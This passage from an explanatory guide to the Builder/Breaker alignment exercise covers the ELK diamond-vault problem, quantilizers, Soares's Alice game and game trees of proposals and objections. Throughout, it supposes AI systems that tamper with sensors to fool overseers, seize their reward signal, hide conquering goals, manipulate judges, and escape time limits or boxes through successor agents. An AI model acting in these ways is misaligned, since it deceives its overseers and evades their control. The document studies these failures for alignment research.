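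Beginners will probably be tempted to skip the third move. Without it, a Breaker can object to behaviour that no system could avoid, and nobody will notice, because nobody has said what success would look like.

### Three patches

The human simulator does well in training because the labels contain only what someone watching the video would believe. The Builder's first patch is to get labels from someone who knows more. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the other humans, and then labels the result. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a human could think of. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and uses 9. An observer checks 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates this observer now gets the answer wrong in training, while the direct translator gets it right.

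The Breaker replies with a better simulator, which does the best reasoning it can with the human's concepts. It checks all hundred weaknesses, finds number 9 and matches the operator's label. It makes mistakes only when the predictor itself has missed the tampering, and the direct translator makes the same mistakes in those cases. Later the AI exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows, and this reporter says the diamond is safe. The break rules out this patch and any other that relies on labels people could have worked out using concepts they already have.

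The next patch is therefore to teach people new concepts, with AI assistants helping them do science until they understand the transistors too. Such assistants might be untrustworthy, but the authors assume for the sake of argument that they are honest. Their objection is that science may be a much less efficient way to learn some things than gradient descent, the automatic process that adjusts a network's numbers during training and gave the predictor its knowledge. For example, training a model to predict how a protein folds may take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain why it folds that way.

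This matters because the authors want a method that costs only a little more than building the unsafe AI. With that budget, people may never learn all the concepts the predictor uses. A reporter that reasons with the best concepts people can develop would then pass every test but miss any tampering that depends on the predictor's other concepts. A Builder willing to spend a hundred times as much can reject this break, so players need to write any cost limit into the task.

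In the third patch, a computer searches for the change to the human Bayes net that would let people predict the videos best, and people adopt the result instead of trying to discover the predictor's knowledge themselves. This could close the gap between science and gradient descent. But the best net for predicting videos may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". People could then make excellent predictions with it but couldn't use it to tell whether the diamond is in the room.

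The authors admit that this brings them back to where they started, although they don't think it proves the problem insoluble. They compare the problem to aliens giving humanity the code for a simulation of our universe. Humans might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover those rules, but perhaps only a few to work out which parts of the code correspond to everyday things. They want a description of how people would recognise the right correspondence, but they don't have one.

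### Penalising the bad reporter

The Builder can also leave the labels alone and add a penalty for some feature of the bad reporter, so that training minimises the reporter's error on the questions plus the penalty. With perfect labels the two reporters make the same errors, so training selects the one with the smaller penalty.

One candidate is a penalty on complexity. The human simulator needs a whole model of human thinking, whereas the direct translator only needs something like a dictionary between the two nets. But as the predictor gets larger, the dictionary may keep growing while the human model stays the same size. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, even "how many people are in the room?" could need a very long entry. For a large enough predictor, the penalty then favours the human simulator, which is the wrong reporter. The authors think essentially every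 complexity penalty has this weakness, so they don't specify one.

A penalty on computing time does better. The human simulator has to work out its answer, while the direct translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done. The Breaker can point out that the reasoning needed in training may be easy, in which case the simulator would use little computing time. The authors consider this a weaker break than the earlier ones. They can't rule out a clever set of training questions that would give the direct translator a lasting advantage, and they leave the proposal unresolved.

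They also try rewarding reporters that rely on the early stages of the predictor's calculation. An honest reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond. The human simulator seems to need the finished video, because a later clue might reveal the theft. To break this proposal, they imagine a thief who tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once he has tampered with it, it is certain that no human will believe the diamond is gone, even though it is still undecided whether he will take it. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as either the diamond is secure or people are bound to think so will therefore finish before the honest one.

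Even after all these breaks, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that the problem can be solved in the worst case. Christiano and colleagues had first thought that the hard part was finding any training score that would favour the direct translator. Several of their ideas seemed to manage this in the simplest version of the problem, and they were no longer sure there was a fundamental difficulty at all. They might only be facing a series of technical problems with particular methods. (A later reviewer under ARC's announcement believed that the problem was still open.)

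### What the Builder owes the Breaker

In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski asks the Builder to make few, plausible assumptions, state them clearly, reason soundly at every step and reach a meaningful guarantee of safety. The proposal to train on easy questions relies on an implausible assumption, that a reporter which does well on easy questions will be honest about hard ones.

Demski's example of how to do it right is the quantilizer, an AI design that avoids choosing the best action it can find. It ranks the actions a human might take by how well they would achieve the goal, then picks at random from, say, the top 1%, weighting each action by how likely the human would be to choose it. No action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was for the human, so if the human would do something catastrophic one time in a million, the quantilizer will do so at most one time in 10,000.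 Demski admires that the Builder doesn't have to define "catastrophic", since this limit holds whatever the word means.

The quantilizer also gives the Breaker something definite to attack. According to Demski, one of the Breaker's jobs is to find a plausible case in which an assumption is false. People will want the AI to do unusual tasks, to which the one-in-a-million figure may not apply. The Breaker's other job is to find a bad outcome that is consistent with all the assumptions. The guarantee covers only a single decision, so if the system makes 10,000 independent decisions, each with the maximum risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63% even if every assumption holds.

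If an assumption is implausible, the Builder has to replace it or find better support for it. If the argument has a hole, the Builder can fill it with more detailed reasoning or a further explicit assumption, such as a limit on the number of decisions. The Breaker doesn't have to prove that the hole can't be filled.

### Large breaks and fussy ones

Demski wants a break to rule out as many similar proposals as possible. The human simulator does this well because it doesn't depend on the layout of the vault, the number of training questions or the type of network. A Builder who offers to collect twice as many easy questions therefore hasn't patched anything. A Breaker can test a break by thinking of the easiest changes the Builder could make and seeing whether the break still works.

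Christiano and colleagues start with a loose idea that could lead to many different training methods, and the Breaker tries to defeat all of them together. If that is too hard, the Builder adds detail to make the Breaker's job easier. The researchers also ignore some trivial breaks, such as a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana". They expect ordinary training techniques to deal with that, so they would learn nothing about the proposal from it.

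If a Breaker can only come up with a fussy technical objection, this suggests that the Builder's plan looks plausible as it stands and that the players have to make it more precise before they can judge it. Demski explains that a Breaker who thought the whole plan was doomed should have given a larger counterexample, if possible. Plans and objections naturally start out informal and become more technical as the game goes on.

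But the Breaker may have a vague feeling that the plan is doomed and only be able to raise technical objections. Demski thinks these are useful either way. If the feeling is wrong, they help the Builder improve the plan, and if it is right, they at least rule out proposals one at a time. With beginners, the objections may also be only technical because neither player knows enough to see a larger flaw. A facilitator should ask whether the Breaker looked for one before treating a technical objection as a good sign.

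### Questions, slogans and predictions

In *Alignment Game Tree*, the players propose training one model to learn human values as they exist in the world, then training another model on the resulting reward signal. One reply is "How do we know we've trained this properly?" Another is that the plan doesn't by itself solve inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained model to pursue the goal it was trained on.

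Neither reply is a break. The question applies to every proposal that involves training, so it doesn't help the Builder find what is wrong with this one. The remark about inner alignment names a real category of failure but doesn't describe a specific failure. A break might go like this. The value model learned what people care about from records of what they praised. The other model learns that staging scenes people would praise earns more reward than helping anyone, and as it becomes more capable, it concentrates on staging them. The Builder can respond to this, perhaps by changing the records or by arguing that staging would be harder than helping.

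Christiano wants a failure story to end with something bad happening. He may start from "the algorithm didn't work and then something bad happened", then ask how the model is thinking and why this leads to the disaster. If he finds a contradiction as he adds details, he drops the story. He can't specify everything, so after a limited number of attempts he has to decide whether the story is plausible enough, which he acknowledges takes discretion.

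"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives more definite conditions. The Breaker has to argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is clearly wrong, and that it has the information to know better. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake meets the second condition. A thief who replaces it atom by atom over many years doesn't, because people could reasonably disagree about when it stopped being the same diamond. Clear cases like the quick swap also let players avoid arguing about the definition of knowledge, which the report doesn't claim to provide.

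Demski's example of an AI that seizes its own reward signal showed that a break isn't a prediction either. The same break applies to anything people try to teach an AI through feedback, because the feedback also fits an AI that has learned to model the feedback process and aims for good marks. The human simulator is one case of this, so a trainee who has understood it can expect to use the break again.

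Demski also considers a patch for this break. Normally an AI gets feedback only on the situation it is in, so it can never learn for certain that seizing the signal is bad. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt and colleagues propose a system in which feedback can also cover other situations. People could then describe a case in which the AI has corrupted its signal and give that case a low score. Demski replies that if the judges are in a different situation from the AI's current one, the AI might try to manipulate them instead.

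Players who forget that a break isn't a prediction can give up on a proposal too early. In his comment on Demski's essay, Turner imagines an AI that has learned from ordinary data and from imitating people, and then gets rewards for approaching a diamond. He conjectures that it won't yet be modelling its own training in detail, so the early rewards may attach to the idea of a diamond and not to the training process. He often sees players conclude from the break that simple reward training won't work. He would rather they ask what conditions would make an AI model its feedback, which people can test.

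### Disputing a break

Builders who always respond with a patch miss the fifth move. A discussion under ARC's announcement shows how much that move can add. A reader proposed comparing states in the AI's model of the world with states in the human's model. Two states would be close if no sequence of actions could lead the two models to expect different observations. The system would then judge each AI state by the human states near it and flag any AI state with no human state near it.

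One of ARC's researchers replied by describing a state in which the AI has connected the camera and the controls to a box that simulates what the human expects to see. No action would reveal a difference, so the tampered state counts as identical to the good one. The reader thanked the researcher for playing the Breaker but disputed the break. The reader argued, among other things, that the two states earn the same reward, so the AI would have no incentive to look for such an obscure form of tampering.

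The researcher replied that the good state may require the AI to achieve something difficult in the real world. As people set harder tasks, the good state gets harder to reach, while tampering stays about as difficult as before. The original break described a bad state without explaining why the AI would end up there, and the reader's objection led the Breaker to supply that explanation. The researcher still doubted that proposals of this kind could work in the worst case, but admitted they were not at all confident.

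### Soares's game

Soares's narrower game consists almost entirely of this kind of dispute. He described it in late 2022 in an exchange with Holden Karnofsky, who wrote a series of essays on AI risk. Karnofsky published a summary of the exchange as *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*. They discussed a very large language model that developers train to act exactly like Alice, a human alignment researcher. Alice would never do anything monstrous, so a perfect imitation of her would be safe. Soares was about 85% confident that the training would nevertheless produce something dangerous if it produced anything useful. Karnofsky thought this much less likely.

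The arguments in their exchange can serve as moves. The attacker says that the model will do something terrible once its research takes it into unfamiliar situations. The defender replies that the training data shows Alice behaving decently, for example by not murdering someone for money even when she could get away with it, and that training would have corrected a model that predicted otherwise. The attacker answers that the model might have learned that Alice secretly wants to conquer the world. Murdering someone for money would be a bad plan for a would-be conqueror too, so this model makes the same prediction and training never corrects it. The defender now needs training data that distinguishes the real Alice from the conqueror.

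By Soares's rules, the attacker wins if the only such data is exotic and unlikely.

Soares adds two levels of difficulty for the defender. In hard mode, the defender can use only data that people would plausibly produce without trying to avoid the problems Soares has in mind. In easy mode, the defender can also use data that people would produce only if they were trying to avoid those problems. A defender who wins only in easy mode has shown that people can avoid the danger if they anticipate it. Soares would still say that they need someone who can point out the next danger.

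Soares's winning conditions are clearer than those in most versions of the exercise, but players can still disagree about who has won. Soares calls the game tricky because the players make everything up and find it hard to agree on whose claims are less believable. He suspected that he and Karnofsky each expected to win an idealised version. Soares was confident partly because he had played both sides himself. This didn't persuade Karnofsky, who doubted that Soares had thought the matter through as well as Soares believed. Trainees could reduce such disagreements by agreeing before they start on a few examples of training data that would count as exotic.

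### Getting unstuck and knowing when to stop

Some trainees can't think of a proposal. Langosco says this is common and suggests that they outline what they expect to happen if people build very advanced AI. If the story ends badly, they already have a failure and can look for a way to fix it. They can also borrow a plan from an optimist or a published document.

The Builder should have some faith in the proposal before anyone attacks it. Langosco thinks a plan with a 5–10% chance of working is great for a pessimist. Elsewhere he asks for proposals that the Builder gives more than a 50% chance, leaving aside the general expectation that most proposals fail. These figures are compatible if the higher one measures how convincing the plan looks on its own merits. A Builder who thinks the plan is hopeless even by that measure won't be surprised when it breaks, and won't learn much.

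If the Breaker is stuck, Langosco advises describing the part of the plan that seems weakest in detail, such as exactly how the lab will train the system and what the government will do in the meantime. If the players have to twist the details to make the plan work, they have probably found a flaw. It also helps to show the plan to other people, since almost anyone can design a security system that they can't break themselves.

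The Breaker should aim for one or two serious flaws and leave out anything that seems far-fetched. Langosco considers the breaking finished when the player is much more pessimistic about the proposal as written than they were at the start. It's fine to stay optimistic about the general idea. For example, a trainee might give up on training a reporter with easy questions but still expect some other method of questioning the predictor to work.

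Players following this rule know when to stop, but not whether they are right, because the rule depends on their own confidence, which a persuasive mistake can lower as much as a real flaw. Christiano and colleagues instead stop when they feel they can see who would win, which is usually well before a proposal or counterexample is fully precise. But they should always be able to add more precision, just as a mathematician should be able to expand an informal proof. If they try and fail, they take it as a sign that they trusted their intuition too far. A trainee can use both rules by checking, once her confidence has dropped, whether she can still answer the Builder's next request for detail.

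At some point the Builder also has to stop patching. Extra detail is normally a sign of progress, but Langosco advises dropping a plan once it begins with the whole field jumping through 37 hoops. A patch often adds an assumption, and if the patched plan depends on more unlikely things than the original did, the Builder should probably start again.

Langosco also says a game has stopped being useful if the players are still proposing and breaking but nobody is changing their mind or learning anything. In that case, either the Builder never believed in the proposals or the Breaker doesn't really believe in the flaws. Another round won't help until the players have worked out which it is.

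## Building the tree and finding what recurs

Following one proposal through several patches shows where it fails. To find out whether other proposals fail in the same place, trainees have to write down many of them together in a game tree.

### Two sessions, four weeks apart

In the fellowship programme of late 2022, the groups of two or three built their first tree on the second day. According to *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, they worked in a shared document and listed breaks as sub-bullets under the proposals. The proposer could add patches one level below the breaks, and the critics could attack those patches one level below that, so the indentation showed which entry each one answered.

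Some people don't know how to begin. A reader of *MATS Models* guessed that players would list the common approaches to alignment, then the reasons each one doesn't work, then ways to patch it. Wentworth replied that this was a great place to start.

In the second session, held in week five after they had done their reading, the trainees also had to say which failures kept recurring across different proposals. Wentworth calls these "taut constraints", and the participant's notes describe them as core problems that he thinks researchers need to face directly.

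The term comes from economics. In *constraints and slackness as a worldview generator*, Wentworth discusses the hypothesis that capital was much scarcer relative to labour in medieval and Renaissance China than in Europe. If so, Chinese workers in many different industries should have been doing by hand what Europeans did with machines. Finding this pattern in only one industry would count against the hypothesis. In a game tree, the proposals take the place of the industries. But an economic historian can also check market prices to see how scarce capital was, while trainees have only their own objections.

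Wentworth expects the important bottlenecks to appear once players get deep enough into the tree, and says they often aren't obvious at the start. This is in some tension with his advice to aim for breadth over depth, since a group that attacks twenty proposals once each may find only the most obvious failures.

### The five-minute agent

One branch of *Alignment Game Tree* shows how much depth can matter. The proposal is an AI that does a single limited task, with a five-minute timer and limited resources to keep its impact small. The players call it "strawb-aligned", apparently after a thought experiment about an AI that has to put two identical strawberries on a plate and do nothing else. They also call it myopic, meaning it cares only about the very near future. An agent that runs for only five minutes shouldn't have time to take over anything.

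The Breaker replies that the agent can delegate. Before its time runs out, it can start another five-minute agent, which starts another, and so on forever. It can also build an agent with no time limit. Every agent in the endless chain obeys its timer, so that break is consistent with the proposal's assumptions.

One of the Builder's three patches is to put the same limits on successors or to ban the agent from creating any. The players note that a ban requires a rigorous definition of a successor agent, but they don't try to write one. This is harder than it sounds. If a successor is defined as a running copy of the agent, the agent can write a different program. If it is defined as any program that continues the task, the agent can leave instructions for a person. If it is defined as anything that continues the agent's work after five minutes, the ban covers almost every useful answer,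 because people ask for answers in order to act on them.

Another patch is to box the agent so that its computing power really is bounded. Nobody in the document responds to this. A Breaker could point out that the agent might answer with a program, which its operators might then run outside the box. To rule this out, the Builder would have to say which answers count as successors, so boxing may need the same definition that the ban needs.

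The remaining patch is to make the agent truly value doing the task in only five minutes, so that any plan with subagents scores worse. The Breaker objects that somebody would have to define this value rigorously, and asks whether that is as hard as aligning the AI. The players don't argue for an answer. Defining the value might well be easier, since a clock can measure five minutes and nothing comparable measures human values. But the Builder would still have to say what counts as the agent doing the task itself.

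After one objection the branch seems to be about delegation, but two levels further down it is about defining an agent and its successors. A group that stopped at the first break would have recorded delegation as the problem.

Wentworth's economics also suggests a way to judge these patches. In the comments on his essay, he explains that banking can relieve a shortage of capital but requires enforceable contracts and people with spare money to invest, so it catches on only where those requirements are less of an obstacle than the original shortage. Similarly, a ban on successors is an improvement only if defining "successor" is easier than limiting the agent's impact was.

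### Counting the objections

The document has six other top-level proposals:

- Use an unsupervised model (one trained without labels) to learn human values, then train another model on the resulting reward signal.
- Map a network's goals with interpretability research, which tries to work out what the parts of a network represent, and discard any model with bad goals.
- Define agency mathematically and prove theorems about when networks become agents.
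- Create a "human values shard" in an AI that runs on many habits and heuristics more than on a single utility function. This idea comes from shard theory.
- Have a group of people supervise an AI slightly smarter than any one of them, and repeat the process until the AI is very smart. This is iterated amplification.
- Penalise the AI for using energy or effort.

The players didn't tally their objections. The count below includes all thirteen bullets that raise a difficulty, whether or not the players labelled them "BREAKER". An objection goes under "can't verify" if a perfectly reliable tool for reading what the system has learned would remove it. It goes under "wrong goal" if the system could fail to acquire or keep the right goal even with developers using that tool, and under "can't specify" if it asks for a definition that nobody has supplied.

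| Proposal | Can't verify | Wrong goal | Can't specify | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned values as reward | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Theory of agency | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Five-minute agent | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Human values shard | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Effort penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
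| **Objections** | **4** | **5** | **3** | **1** | **13** |
| **Proposals reached** | **4** | **3** | **3** | **1** | |

The players raise doubts about verification for four of the seven proposals. They ask how anyone would know that the values model was trained properly or that the AI had developed a human values shard. They worry that a goal might look aligned when it isn't. Under iterated amplification, the AI's values could drift too subtly for anyone to catch at any step.

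There are more objections about wrong goals, but they apply to only three proposals. The number of proposals is the better measure of what recurs, because a talkative Breaker can add objections without finding anything new.

Another reader could sort some of these entries differently. If only the eight objections labeled "BREAKER" count, verification comes up against three proposals. If every objection that opens with "How do we know" counts as a doubt about verification, the category gains three objections but no new proposals. The interpretability proposal has an empty bullet where its objection should be, but the players' worry about the theory of agency, that an AI's goals may not be human-interpretable, applies to it at least as well. Including it would raise the count to five. Verification therefore comes up against three to five of the seven proposals, and it is the most common objection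 under each of these counts.

The empty bullet could mean that nobody found a flaw or that the group ran out of time. Players should write down which, since a proposal that survived an attack is much more informative than one nobody attacked.

### From recurring to core

If every successful plan has to solve a certain problem, many plans that ignore it should fail because of it. A recurring difficulty is therefore some evidence of a core difficulty. The evidence is weaker the more often the same objection would have come up even if the difficulty weren't a core one.

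Suppose Breakers raise a core difficulty against 80% of proposals, and a popular but unimportant objection against 40%. Each proposal that receives the objection then doubles the odds that the difficulty is core (0.8/0.4), and each proposal that doesn't receive it divides the odds by three (0.6/0.2). Six of the seven proposals received at least one objection. Doubts about verification appear under four of those six, so the odds rise by a factor of 2⁴/3², or about 1.8. These percentages are invented, and the missing objections should probably count for less, because many objections go unwritten in a short session. Still, a tally of four out of seven is fairly weak evidence on its own.

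The calculation also treats the proposals as independent, which they aren't. The values model and the human values shard both depend on an AI picking up human values, and one patch for the shard takes those values from an unsupervised model, which is the other proposal. Interpretability and the theory of agency are both ways of recognising an AI's goals. The five-minute agent and the effort penalty both limit what the AI does. So there are about four ideas, and doubts about verification apply to three of them. This is probably typical, since Wentworth has the impression that most newcomers start with the same few ideas.

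To check for this, the group can write one sentence on why each proposal is supposed to work and count proposals with the same sentence only once. It can then add a very different kind of proposal. Langosco's oracle plan, for example, failed because of a rival lab, without anyone misreading the oracle. But a failure may be missing from a branch only because the Builder assumed it away. Langosco's plan assumed that the oracle was harmless, so nobody asked how its owners would know.

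Repeated questions are another reason for caution. Five of the thirteen objections, spread over three proposals, begin with "How do we know". If the Breaker would ask this about every plan, both percentages in the calculation become 100%, and the question's recurrence is not evidence of anything.

The group can fix this by replacing each question with a concrete story of failure and counting only the stories. The drifting values are nearly a story already. For the human values shard, the story might be that developers see the AI behaving kindly and conclude that it has acquired human values, when it has actually learned to please whoever is watching. In both stories, the developers' evidence fits a good system and a bad one equally well. If the stories for the other proposals have this cause too, the group has found a shared cause of failure rather than just a favourite question. If the Breaker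 can't write a story for one of the proposals, that proposal comes off the tally.

In the comments on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski recommends keeping a growing list of types of counterexample. This is a sensible way to avoid forgetting them, but, as with Yudkowsky's list, it is safer to show it to the group after they have tried without it.

A failure can also recur because every branch depends on the same assumption. The players handle one such case well. Under iterated amplification, the Breaker raises a "sharp left turn", in which the AI's capabilities generalise to new situations but its alignment doesn't. The players agree that this would be a break. But they argue that if progress is slow, a group of agents at one level of intelligence can supervise an agent at the next level, and by induction people can supervise arbitrarily intelligent agents. So this objection depends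 on a sudden jump, unlike the objection about drifting values, where small steps hide the drift.

The shard proposal provides a similar test. It drops the assumption that the AI mainly pursues a single utility function, but the doubt about verification still appears. A group can run this test deliberately by writing a suspected assumption at the top of the tree, supposing it is false, and replaying the branches that used it. Most of these branches still share the assumption that developers train a system first and find out afterwards what it has learned. If the failure disappears without that assumption, it applies only to one way of building AI, though that may still be the way that matters.

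Trainees can then look for outside evidence about the assumption. The day after the second session, Wentworth had trainees find the closest real-world analogy to a strategy they were interested in. As an example, he compared a scheme in which AI systems debate each other to a jury trial. He thinks juries' poor record at reaching the truth is a pretty bad sign for debate.

An objection that applies to everything can still be hard to interpret. Demski argued to Turner that a large enough network may already contain, by chance, subnetworks that model the training process as well as ones that do what the developers want, so training has to distinguish between them. Turner replied that people could make this kind of argument against any loss function, even a hypothetical perfect one. He accepted that this breadth didn't make the argument less credible, but he thought it was wrong for other reasons,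 including that it singled out modelling the training process from a very wide range of motivations that early training could strengthen. Another comment suggested that the argument might be the cleanest explanation of why alignment is so hard.

Turner had listed the possibilities earlier. If the loss can't distinguish the two kinds of network, either the argument is wrong, the bad outcome is unavoidable, or there is some way to keep the argument from applying to very large networks. Demski favoured a version of the last option, expecting that developers would need a loss that depends on the network's internals as well as its outputs. The group can't tell from a tally which possibility is true, and it has found a requirement for successful proposals only if the last one is.

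### Merging branches

*MATS Models* tells players to look for recurring patterns and consolidate them when the tree becomes unmanageable, which should happen pretty quickly. Both strategies and failures can recur. For example, one patch for the human values shard is really the unsupervised values model, so the group can join the two branches. Every objection to the values model then applies to the patch too, and the group doesn't have to come up with it again. Wentworth suggested that sticky notes on a wall might work better than a nested list, and they would be easier to move.

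Players can merge too much, so a reasonable rule is to join two breaks only if the same patch would remove both. For example, developers could use a reliable tool for reading an AI's values to check whether the shard had developed, but the tool wouldn't make the shard override the AI's other habits. These are separate problems, even though the players introduced both with "How do we know". It also helps to keep the original wording under each merged heading, in case the group later wants to split it.

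*Technical alignment game tree draft*, another surviving tree, is an example of a more consolidated version. It groups strategies by the kind of AI they assume. The largest group covers systems trained end to end by reinforcement learning, meaning training on rewards. Too much optimisation on any plausible objective leads such an AI to game it. Every strategy in the group has to avoid this failure, so the tree states it once at the top instead of repeating it under each one. One strategy is to make the objective harder to game as the agent improves. Another is to teach the agent to value honesty before it starts deceiving. A third relies on the hope that an AI which has learned to predict the world already knows most of what it needs to know about human values.

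The other groups start from something the strategy takes for granted, such as AI systems that imitate people at a human level or "unrealistically good interpretability". This makes shared assumptions much easier to see than they would be in a list of proposals.

Sorting the draft's six strategies by the same rules gives a rather different tally. Three run into trouble because the right goal doesn't survive greater capability or unfamiliar situations. Two fail because people can't see well enough what the AI is doing or thinking. The sixth needs a way to separate a person's irrationalities from her real goals, and it is unclear whether the proposed method would draw the line where people would want it. All three kinds of difficulty recur, but verification is no longer the most common, so one tree seems good enough for finding candidates but not for ranking them.

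Some proposals are also attempts to solve a difficulty in another branch. The theory of agency could supply the definition of a successor that the five-minute agent needs, and interpretability could show whether a human values shard had developed. The group should draw these connections without treating the difficulties as solved. Otherwise it is playing Benson-Tilsen's shell game, in which each proposal relies on another to solve the hard part.

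### The inverse game

Once a group has a candidate, Benson-Tilsen suggests turning it into a much bolder claim. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, he advises researchers whose proposal has failed to generalise widely and say "no alignment proposal can work unless it does X". They then argue against that claim, an exercise he calls an inverse of the Builder/Breaker game. He admits that such a strong claim is much more likely to be wrong, but the aim is to have a hypothesis at all, without becoming overconfident in it.

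The tally from the session suggests that no proposal can work unless it lets developers verify what the system has learned. To find a counterexample, the critic now has to look for a plan that works without letting them do so.

The five-minute agent is an obvious candidate. If its limits hold, it might be safe whatever it has learned, and its Builder only has to verify the limits. A more careful claim is that developers must either verify what a system has learned or limit the damage it can do if it has learned the wrong thing. A critic could also point out that people might not build the system. Demski says that not creating powerful AI would be the ideal answer if it were an option. The claim should therefore cover only proposals that involve building it. After two rounds, the group has a narrower claim and knows that containment is an alternative worth examining.

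Benson-Tilsen's own examples stop at the generalisation. In one, a researcher studies neurons for a while and decides that this is too indirect a way to understand human minds. She might generalise that studying minds indirectly always takes a lot of work and doesn't necessarily reveal much of what matters about them, and then apply this to interpretability research on neural networks. In the other, a researcher realises that a chess-playing AI is too simple to be very relevant, and considers whether anything that isn't mind-like will fail to teach her much of what she needs to know about minds.

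The claim about indirect access is easy to start arguing against. Another exercise in Wentworth's programme began from the observation that microscopes were essential to biology and telescopes to astronomy. Both instruments give indirect access to their subjects and were worth the trouble. Benson-Tilsen could reply that minds are different, but he would then have to say how, and his answer would be a more useful claim than the original.

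He also suggests asking, "How could I have thought that faster?" For the five-minute agent, the answer might be to ask what would count as getting around any proposed limit. A trainee who does this at the start will probably reach the problem of defining a successor without going through three patches first.

### Choosing a concept to clarify

Demski uses the tree to find out which concepts need work. He reports that when people play the game, terms such as "optimization", "agent", "values" and "beliefs" keep coming up, and that confusion about them seems to block progress. He calls clearing up this kind of confusion "deconfusion" and associates it with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation. He contrasts it with an approach like Christiano's, in which researchers come to understand the problem better by working through partial solutions. The game can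 combine the two, because researchers can see from the breaks which unclear terms are blocking progress.

Once players have listed the terms that their plan leaves vague, they try to define each one more technically, adding any further unclear concepts that come up to the list. In the session document, "human values" appears under three proposals, and so does "agent" or "agency". "Successor" appears under only one, but a patch there can't go ahead without a definition of it. It seems better to choose terms because a patch depends on defining them than because they appear often, since people can use a vague word repeatedly without anything depending on it.

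"Agent" would be a good choice by this standard, because the definition of a successor agent and the theory of agency both depend on some idea of what an agent is. The choice is unlikely to isolate a problem completely, though. A commenter on Demski's essay had the sense that nobody has yet split alignment into even two sub-problems that people can work on almost independently.

Players also have to decide how good a definition must be. Wentworth looks for "true names", his term for concepts that still hold when a powerful system optimises for them. Demski doesn't think this is exactly wrong, but says that it sounds like magic and is a bit restrictive. He wants descriptions that are robust enough for the plan that uses them. The quantilizer fails under too much optimisation, but its theory defines how much is too much, and the design stays within that limit without needing a definition of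 "catastrophe". Before a trainee spends months defining an agent, she should check whether some patch works without that definition.

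## Whether the exercise teaches reflexive pessimism

By the time a group has filled a game tree, it has usually rejected most of what it proposed. The trainees have learned something about alignment if the breaks were good, but otherwise they have mainly practised rejecting things.

### Assuming one danger after another

In the comments on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Alex Turner complains that players assume one speculative danger after another. His complaint is about how the Builder responds to a break. Suppose the Breaker points out that an AI trained on rewards might come to care about the reward process itself. The Builder treats this as settled and designs something more complicated to avoid it. The Breaker finds a danger in the new design, and the Builder treats that as settled too. After a few rounds, the players are considering only contorted solutions and still haven't found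 out whether the first danger was real.

Turner illustrates what he thinks they lose with an AI that gets rewards for approaching a diamond. He conjectures that the AI won't yet have a detailed model of its own training, so early rewards may strengthen its concept of a diamond instead. Gradient descent changes a network only where a change would improve its score, so once the diamond concept produces the rewarded behaviour, there is little left to improve. A circuit that models the training process would get almost no reinforcement and might never develop.

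Turner admitted that this argument might fail. But he didn't think that possibility justified an extremely complicated scheme to stop the AI from modelling its feedback, when plain reward training might be the best setting for solving the problem. He also suggested an experiment in which researchers take an AI that has learned by imitation, use interpretability tools to find the concepts behind its decisions, and see which of them reward training strengthens.

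The experiment matters because he thinks the way people should use their current probabilities depends on when they have to choose. If they had to pick a scheme tomorrow, they should go by those probabilities. But if they are only judging whether an approach is promising, and can still learn more about it, they don't have to treat their uncertainty as fixed. Suppose a simple approach has a 30% chance of working and a complicated one has a 40% chance, independently of each other. A team that has to choose today should choose the complicated one. With a perfectly reliable test of the simple approach, the team could use it if it passed and switch to the complicated one if it failed, for a total chance of success of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 58%. These numbers are invented and real tests are less reliable, but players who drop the simple approach at the first plausible break never test it.

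Demski replies that the Builder can argue back or run a test. This fits his view of the game as a kind of search, in which players examine the promising branches more closely and return to the others when they get stuck. A counterexample should make a branch seem less promising without permanently ruling it out.

He then considered that Turner might be describing a bias toward treating counterexamples as decisive and forgetting to reopen branches. He was tempted to blame this on his own use of the method, and asked why the method itself would be biased. One possible reason is that neither player is responsible for reopening a branch. The Breaker succeeds by finding a break and the Builder by patching it, which is often quicker than arguing that the break is improbable.

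Turner sketched a round that he would find productive. The Breaker says that the AI might seize its reward, because caring about reward would score well in training. The Builder accepts that this is possible but gives reasons to think the risk is fairly low. The Breaker asks what kind of training algorithm the Builder is assuming and, after the Builder answers, raises the more specific danger that a large network might already contain a part that maximises reward. Turner was criticising the game as he remembered it, and said he didn't know much about how Demski played.

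Demski and Turner did not settle how much can be learned about stronger systems from experiments on present ones. Demski admitted to a bias against such evidence. He thought Turner's beliefs fit a picture in which humans, current AI and future AI all belong to one continuous, fairly uniform region. Demski wasn't willing to assume this, and he compared testing present systems to looking for what lies over the next hill by checking only this side of it. He also thought that failure could be so extreme that humanity gets only one attempt. He said that an untrained person given a day to design a bridge would probably do best to deliver no design.

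The disagreement narrowed. Turner expected training to move mostly away from circuits that model the training process, because other circuits are simpler. Demski replied that he would regard the worry about deceptive AI as basically solved if people had good reason to think that some measure of simplicity ruled out networks that model their own training. He knew of no such measure, and he thought the simplest program that fits a lot of data about our universe might well be one that models the universe. Turner answered that he was making a weaker claim, only that an AI wouldn't model its training or deceive anyone right away. Early training would build simple features, which would then influence what the AI learned later.

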